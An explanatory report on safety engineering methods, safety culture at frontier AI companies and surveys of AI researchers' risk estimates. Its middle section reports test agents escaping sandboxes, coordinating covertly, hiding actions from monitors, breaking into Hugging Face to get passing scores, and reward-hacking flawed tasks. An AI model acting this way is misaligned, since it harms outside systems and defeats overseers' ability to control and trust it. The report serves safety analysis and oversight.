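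In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists what each part of a system should do and how it could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to work on first. If a program that looks for tumours misses them on scans from an older machine, the team might score this 9 × 4 × 8 = 288. A crash that everybody notices might get 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. Multiplying the scores can rank a rare disaster below a nuisance. A failure with a severity of 10, a likelihood of 1 and a detection score of 5 gets 50, while one that scores 4 on everything gets 64.

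System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the loss that people want to prevent, here a patient's death from untreated cancer. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Managers set the radiologists' workload, and the radiologists, advised by the program, decide which scans to open. For each control action, the analysts consider when taking it, omitting it or mistiming it would be unsafe, and then look for what could cause this. They might realise that once managers have bought the program, they will raise the daily quota, so radiologists will stop checking the scans it tells them to skip, and nobody will hear about the missed tumours until much later. No part has broken in that scenario, so an FMEA could easily overlook it. STPA doesn't require probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them, but its users then need another way to decide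 which hazards deserve attention.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give companies' risk assessments a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast-paced culture. The participants gave first impressions rather than results from a trial. All 30 worked on social and ethical risk, only two were engineers, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and referrals from earlier participants. The participants had more reason than most of their colleagues to welcome such methods, so their doubts about the pace of work are stronger evidence than their approval. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with only eight interviews, also found that the speed of development and a lack of incentives were obstacles.

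The interviews took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the industry has changed a great deal since.

### *Unsafe at any AUC*

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart and colleagues, argues that no value of a performance measure such as AUC makes a system safe. Kroll and Smart also co-wrote the interview study. AUC, the "area under the curve", measures how well a program separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on car makers who blamed crashes on drivers.

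They argue that the AI industry has failed to learn six lessons from past disasters. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and leave hard decisions to operators or users who then take the blame. Their example of the last is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to monitor a car that seldom required her to intervene.

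A good example of misjudged risk in machine learning is a program that American health organisations used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had received less care than white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that predicting costs would introduce it, and more accurate cost predictions would not have helped.

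Kroll and colleagues doubt that companies can correct such problems by adding a safety culture. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior's decision stands depends on the organisation having agreed beforehand to accept the resulting loss, instead of arguing about it each time. Without that agreement, appointing an official critic achieves little. In experiments, groups mostly ignored a devil's advocate when they knew somebody had assigned the role. Researchers have proposed many standard forms for documenting data and models, but hardly anyone has tested whether the forms make a system safer.

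The warning also applies to the features listed at the end of the previous section, since a company could have every one of them on paper. This is a reason to check whether an authority has ever used its power to stop operations.

Some software companies already follow the kind of discipline Kroll and colleagues recommend. Site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running, work with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, developers must stop releasing new features until the service is stable again. Executives can overrule this, but they must justify the decision afterwards. The practice weakens the excuse that software changes too fast for safety rules. However, the conditions are favourable, because an outage immediately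 costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure to put safety first has to come from outside.

The evidence from Kroll and colleagues is limited because they picked organisations that had disasters, whereas the Berkeley researchers had picked ones with good records. Many companies hurry and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster, so the six lessons can't show how much danger each habit adds. Their account of Chernobyl is also less critical of the operators than the IAEA's 1992 review. They say that practitioners now struggle to connect controls on a model to the hazards of the whole system, and that incentives make this harder, but the studies they cite date from 2019 to 2023. A 2025 study by Kallina and colleagues looked at how American AI companies consult the people their products affect. Companies mostly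 consulted late, looked for commercially useful comments, and rarely asked people who were not users. This is consistent with the older findings, but it concerns consultation, not hazard analysis.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about existential risk, whether "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think these questions distract from harms that real systems do now. That complaint may be fair, but their position is less convincing as an application of safety science. Safety engineers routinely analyse accidents that have never happened, and the paper itself lists "limited imagination around what could go wrong" as one cause of misjudged risk. An analyst could name loss of control over an AI agent as the loss to prevent and then follow the steps of STPA. The results might show that the danger is remote, but the method gives no reason to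 refuse the analysis.

### When a research field owes these standards

Nearly all of these methods are for systems in use. Most machine learning research produces a paper, some code and a model on a university server, and nobody gets hurt if the model is wrong.

Researchers can make a good case that they should not be held to the standards of safety-critical engineering. Safety depends on what a system does in its surroundings, and a model without a use has no surroundings to analyse. Before carrying out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of an ImageNet classifier, analysts would have to assume a product that used it. Standards also have to suit the stage a technology has reached. The National Academies committee notes that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than anyone would accept from an airline today, and aviation would not exist if they had needed to prove a failure rate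 of one in a billion. Mistakes in a laboratory do little harm, and researchers learn from them quickly. Work on benchmarks has also had practical benefits, since ImageNet spurred the development of the methods that later made computer vision useful. Some safety practices are also beyond a researcher's means, since a doctoral student cannot set up an independent verification team.

However, machine learning research is put into use unusually easily. A wind-tunnel model never carries passengers, but a stranger can download a trained model and put it into a product the same day without telling the researchers who trained it. Researchers also bring their habits into industry, where people who have spent five years improving average accuracy decide what to measure. INSAG took a similar view of the scientists behind nuclear power.

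Some research is also dangerous in itself. A physicist who calculates how neutrons behave doesn't need a licence, but a university that runs a small research reactor does, even if it never sells electricity. An AI company that trains an agent with internet access is closer to the university, since the agent could do damage before anyone publishes a paper or releases a product.

This suggests that the standard should depend on what harm an experiment could do, and to whom, rather than on whether the people running it call it research. It would require little of most researchers, who could report errors separately for the cases that would matter in use and state the conditions in which they tested the model. One extra table would then be enough to stop Model A from looking better than Model B. The case for hazard analysis and for giving someone independent the power to stop the work is much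 stronger for systems that can act on the world while their developers are still training them.

Engineering safety standards may even be too weak for machine learning systems, which, unlike valves, sometimes find ways around a safeguard. Kästner gives the example of a Tetris program that paused the game forever so that it could not lose. He does not think this behavior is usually a serious safety concern in ordinary software products, but he allows that it might become one, and possibly an existential risk, if someone builds artificial general intelligence. An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of three barriers assumes that they fail by chance, and the calculation no longer holds if an agent is trying to get past all three. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so many of them may fail in the same way at the same time.

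## Safety practice inside frontier AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Some of the agents escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to get a passing score.

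OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should not have been able to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat mostly had impossible tasks, which the test's developers had included by mistake.

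On 30 July Anthropic announced that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of hacking ability, in three incidents. It later found a fourth. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic is most worried by a case in which a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

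Eight years earlier, Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist from the National Academies committee, had argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. He said nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve this. He gave the example of face recognition by the South Wales police, which had produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches at 15 public events. Officers with time to check each alarm could cope with that many false ones, but an officer in a gunfight, with the same software in a body camera, could not.

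Dietterich's rule covers deployment, and the 2026 incidents all happened in testing, so a company that followed the rule fully could still have had every one of them. But he also listed habits that apply equally to testing, such as studying near misses and letting anyone halt operations.

### Response to near misses

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In May its agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software service, and by 26 May they had used that service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

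On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. This time OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and told the manufacturer about the fault. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents were back on the internet by another route.

OpenAI did a good deal right in that first week of July, finding the fault and fixing it within two days. But the managers responsible for incidents didn't yet know about the message board or see why cooperation between agents mattered, so they repaired the equipment and did not address the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had also trained some of the agents during the weeks when the message board was available. Those agents may have learned to look for a message board, in which case repairing the service could not have been enough.

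Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It also says it had mostly monitored its models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, not in research.

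The decision of 27 June is partly defensible because critics are judging it in hindsight. Large companies get many security alerts, and without knowing how many similar ones proved harmless, an outsider can't tell how bad the decision was. It may have been normalisation of deviance, or a judgement made on a busy Saturday by people who knew only part of what was happening. However, the responders knew that agents were passing messages and using the service to get somewhere they shouldn't. They still let the test continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

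Anthropic had discarded or delayed work in response to some warning signs before its incidents came to light. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two cases from the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In February the company discarded three days of training after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing the work. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that checked them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and withdrew those until they were fixed.

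Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated system's warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic's monitoring also largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents occurred.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused the actual incidents, because the ordinary models had much less training on flawed tasks and Anthropic's later investigation found no single root cause.

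### Reporting incidents

Neither company discovered its incidents quickly, and in each case information from outside helped.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An alert about other activity, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Late July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
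| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Collecting records for METR |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, which is fast by most industries' standards. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own records.

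The best evidence of a working reporting system is that OpenAI's published disclosure in 2026 led a competitor to find three incidents it had not known about. In 1974, by contrast, United's warning never reached TWA. However, OpenAI published its disclosure after the victim had already reported the attack, and the earlier warnings from May and June, which were near misses, stayed inside the company until August. A confidential scheme like aviation's is meant to spread news of near misses before anyone gets hurt.

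Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a group of them, including the run with the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. In July it had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were reckless, and that they were biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The IAEA's panel also had to revise its account of Chernobyl, six years after first publishing it.

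Companies sometimes disclose failures that nobody else would have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons were not running on its contractors' conversations. Although the lapse reflects badly on Anthropic's controls, the fact that the company disclosed it is a good sign about its reporting. As with the nursing units that recorded more errors, a company that admits to more failures is not necessarily more dangerous.

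AI companies have disclosed less when answering outsiders' questions. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, and what rules determined when staff had to tell management, the government or the people affected. He also pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

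Anthropic has since promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report to managers. The number of near misses, which Casar wanted, would be more useful than either for judging whether safety is improving.

### Authority to stop

Both companies have stopped work when it was expensive to do so. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the family of models mainly responsible for the break-in, except for one copy that it overlooked until 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Casar noted when he asked whether Anthropic would do the same. After another escape in September, it paused training for the second time in three months, according to *We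 can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026).

Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. In the spring, before anyone knew of the incidents, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Its reasons were that its models had become worth stealing and that its use of agents had outgrown its defences.

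These pauses suggest that both companies care about more than appearances. Each could have done less, and each lost time in a race where both believe time matters a great deal. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue, and judged its own reasons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, did not need the owner's agreement to close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

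OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI reports that these bodies have reviewed the repairs. Such review is useful, but it is much easier than stopping a profitable project against the wishes of the people running it.

OpenAI's new rule for its staff looks more promising. When a monitor raises a severe alarm, people are alerted at any hour and can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people who want to continue therefore have to show that continuing is safe, the reverse of what happened before the Challenger launch. The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders knew that the activity was real.

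In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered the alarm, and it had not yet settled who had the authority to make which decisions in such an incident.

The rule also depends on the monitors detecting something. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation did not confirm this, because it did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. It did find that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, all on a small scale.

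Anthropic tried something similar, with mixed results. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. But the monitors that review the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them too.

Anthropic argues against relying on each company to slow down alone. It distinguishes decisions inside one company from rules that stop competitors from racing each other to lower standards, and it wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for such rules. The argument is reasonable, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. It is also convenient, because it lets a company call for a slowdown while continuing at full speed. The company's conduct when it could wait without falling behind is therefore better evidence than its support for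 a rule that doesn't exist yet.

### Outside investigation and audit

METR needed an invitation to investigate OpenAI, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an airline without one. METR's account of the terms is unusually frank. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The records were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

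The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them, but an accident investigator with legal powers would not have to consider whether companies would invite them again.

The investigation mostly covered what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training or the planned repairs. So the public has only OpenAI's account of the matters most relevant to safety culture, such as why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI did hire outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, who helped check its findings. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which would examine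 whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks such investigations could take weeks or months.

Outside assessment had begun before the incidents. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The terms of outside assessment have varied a good deal since then.

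On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give a METR team access much like that of its own employees. The details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report which adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

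Other reviews came out under terms agreed earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed one chapter of the August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

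| METR's work | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' runs | Could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
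| Team based at Anthropic, from October | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, but without customer data or model designs | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute |

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the details could help other companies go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing a roadmap would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He may well be right, and nuclear inspectors also keep secrets. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of its evidence, which makes its independence more important.

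Anthropic's risk report serves part of the purpose of a safety case and gives outsiders claims to challenge. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The second conclusion is some evidence that METR uses its independence, because a reviewer who only wanted to please the client would have left it out.

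METR is also investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents under an extendable eight-week agreement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November assessment is separate from that investigation. The assessment therefore shouldn't be read as a verdict on the incidents.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but it still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons under an arrangement that requires Anthropic's approval before publication. The terms reported by NDTV cover access and publishing, and do not include any power to halt a training run.

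Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had proposed something more systematic in January. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and not only its products. That would have taken in the tests that went wrong in July. They define four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend this as a minimum for all frontier AI.
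- Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

METR's team at Anthropic appears to be near level 2, but no one can be sure unless METR describes its access in more detail.

Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. Auditors would need accreditation, and a separate body could revoke it. Their model for this "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies.

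Several of the proposals nevertheless resemble arrangements in nuclear power and aviation. Giving a company's board the full report and the public a shorter version is a compromise between the secrecy of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and open publication. Reviews after serious incidents would serve some of the same purposes as an accident board. The paper also proposes that governments decide what insurers must cover, and INPO's influence over its members comes partly from insurance.

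One weakness the proposal shares with INPO is that auditors can find a danger without being able to stop it. A company might lose customers or government contracts after a bad report, but if it expects to be first with a very powerful system, it might accept that loss. Several people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would benefit from more auditing. That doesn't make them wrong, and they asked for limits on auditors as well as on companies.

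Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued for outside scrutiny of AI companies at a briefing in September, saying "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". Gioino reports Chan's concern that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without internal safeguards. Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not say which.

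### Staff who object

Dietterich's summary of high-reliability organisations includes the rule that anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May evidently saw the problem, but it would be worth knowing whether anyone on the team asked for the runs to stop, whom they asked, and how that person responded. The 30-minute rule protects responders by giving them permission to interrupt expensive work, since an employee who follows a rule is harder to blame than one who objects without one. It offers less protection to a researcher who thinks the whole project is unwise but has no alarm to cite.

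Anthropic allows its employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators in the inquiry into the company's incidents. METR has also asked developers to let it interview staff in private. As in NASA's reporting scheme for pilots, the person listening has no power over the speaker's job. But pilots can file a report at any time, and their protection against penalties is written down. Permission to talk to an investigator does not by itself protect employees from a manager who later guesses who talked. Anthropic's August post describes monitors and sandboxes in detail but does not discuss protection for employees who object.

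The same access could be used to measure safety climate. For its November assessment, METR drew on interviews and informal polls of Anthropic's employees. Those using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The polls were about productivity, which informal polls measure poorly, but they show that an outsider can question the staff of a frontier company and publish the answers.

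A sound survey of safety climate would need to state who was invited, how many replied and exactly what they were asked. Without those details, readers cannot tell whom a percentage of worried or silent employees represents. The survey would also have to be anonymous, with the answers held by someone other than the employer. EUROCONTROL's questionnaire, with its follow-up workshops, would be a good starting point. Brundage and colleagues already list safety culture among the slow-changing things that auditors should periodically examine in depth. The most useful question might be whether employees spoke up the last time they thought a test or training run should stop, and what happened next.

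## What surveys of AI researchers have found

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask how likely a disaster is and which dangers deserve attention, but not whether anyone spoke up about a dangerous test. Most are sent to people who have published papers, regardless of who employs them. Such a survey would record the 5 per cent estimate given by Marta, the invented speech researcher, and perhaps her ranking of dangers, but not that she held back a voice-cloning tool for three months.

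The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. 170 people answered. On average, they saw about a one-in-three chance that machines able to do most human jobs would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. People who attend conferences on human-level AI presumably think such machines are possible, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

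Many of the later figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and summarises several surveys by other people. The 2024 results came out only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio described them in detail.

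Two other projects used different methods. The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (published in March 2026) let respondents name their own worries.

Several questions in the table concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

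| Fieldwork | Who answered | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 170 | Long-run effect of machines that can do most human jobs | About a one-in-three chance that it is bad or extremely bad |
| 2016 | ESPAI: NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 in the whole survey | Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad, such as human extinction | Median 5% |
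| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 in the whole survey | The same | Median 2% |
| June–August 2022 | ESPAI: NeurIPS and ICML authors | 559 | The same | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 in the whole survey | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters and experts | 162 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts |
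| October 2023 | ESPAI: authors at six venues | 2,704 | Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| October 2023 | The same | 1,321 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| October 2023 | The same | 661 | Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | Median 10% |
| December 2024 | ESPAI: authors at the same six venues | 1,489 for three versions together | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | General version: median 10%, mean 18.3%. All versions: 51% gave at least 10% |
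| Published March 2026 | AI researchers | More than 4,000 | Greatest worry, in the respondent's own words | 3% named existential risk |

### Extinction and loss of control in the 2023 survey

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts put most questions to only some of the respondents to keep the questionnaire short, so the number of answers varies by question.

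Nearly all respondents answered a question in which they had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. One might have expected these numbers to rise, because between the two surveys OpenAI released ChatGPT and many well-known researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

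The respondents are hard to sort into optimists and pessimists. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. This version set no deadline and did not specify how AI would cause the outcome, so respondents could include a war fought with AI weapons or a disease that terrorists had designed with a chatbot's help. Another version added a deadline of a hundred years.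 Of the 655 people who answered it, 41 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of those who answered the general version.

The remaining version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the median was 5 per cent for all but one of the extinction questions in 2023, and 10 per cent for the exception. The exception must be the control version, because 51 per cent of the people who answered it gave at least 10 per cent, and fewer than half did on each of the others. One cause cannot be more likely to produce these outcomes than all causes together, but different people answered the control version and the general one, and wording can affect answers. The question covers only losses of control that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment,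 so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent thought the chance was at least about even for all but one, that a system would "take actions to attain power". Grace and colleagues note that a prominent argument for extinction-level danger depends on this trait. In response to another question, 61 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

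### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Both figures for the general question, 5 per cent and 16.2 per cent, come from the same 1,321 answers. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. The median is the answer in the middle, 5. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by nine:

(0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 70) / 9 = 148 / 9 ≈ 16.4

The two highest answers account for 110 of the 148 points. If the most pessimistic researcher raised her answer from 70 to 90, the mean would rise to 18.7 and the median would stay at 5.

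The real answers are lopsided in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Nobody can answer less than zero, so a sceptic can be at most 5 points below the median of 5 per cent, while a pessimist can be up to 95 points above it.

The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean gives more weight to the minority who think a disaster is likely, which is reasonable for a reader who wants to combine the respondents' opinions and has no idea which of them are right. But it would be misleading to say that AI researchers "think the risk is 16 per cent", because the mean can be 16 per cent even if hardly any of them hold that view.

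The median probabilities for a set of outcomes also don't have to add up to 100 per cent, even if each respondent's answers do. In the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Zhang and colleagues, the medians for the five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from best to worst, were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 per cent, which total 75.

Kauk was mainly interested in how language models would answer the same question. He put it to 241 of them. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Counting the models as another panel of experts would be a mistake, because they may simply be repeating some of the published figures. In 18 per cent of cases, their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources.

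### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. (AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.)

On the general question, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The mean for the three versions combined was 18.2 per cent. Of the respondents, 51 per cent gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

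The median for the general question had therefore doubled in a little over a year, though opinion probably changed much less than this suggests. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who answered this version gave at least 10 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 once that share passes half. Across the three versions used in 2023, weighted by the number of answers to each, between 46 and 47 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more. The comparable figure for 2024 is four or five points higher, and the mean for the general question rose by about two points.

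Respondents have also come to expect HLMI sooner. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that it would be feasible by 2061. That date hardly changed in the 2022 survey, but moved to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines that could take over every occupation, the 2024 date was 2098. The definitions and surrounding questions differ, but nobody has fully explained the gap between the two 2024 dates.

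The answers date from December 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. A survey taken now might get quite different answers. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from.

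### Priority for safety research

AI Impacts has also asked in every round how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The share of respondents who answered "more" or "much more" has grown:

| Survey | Answers to this question | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | Not given by Portfolio | 72% |

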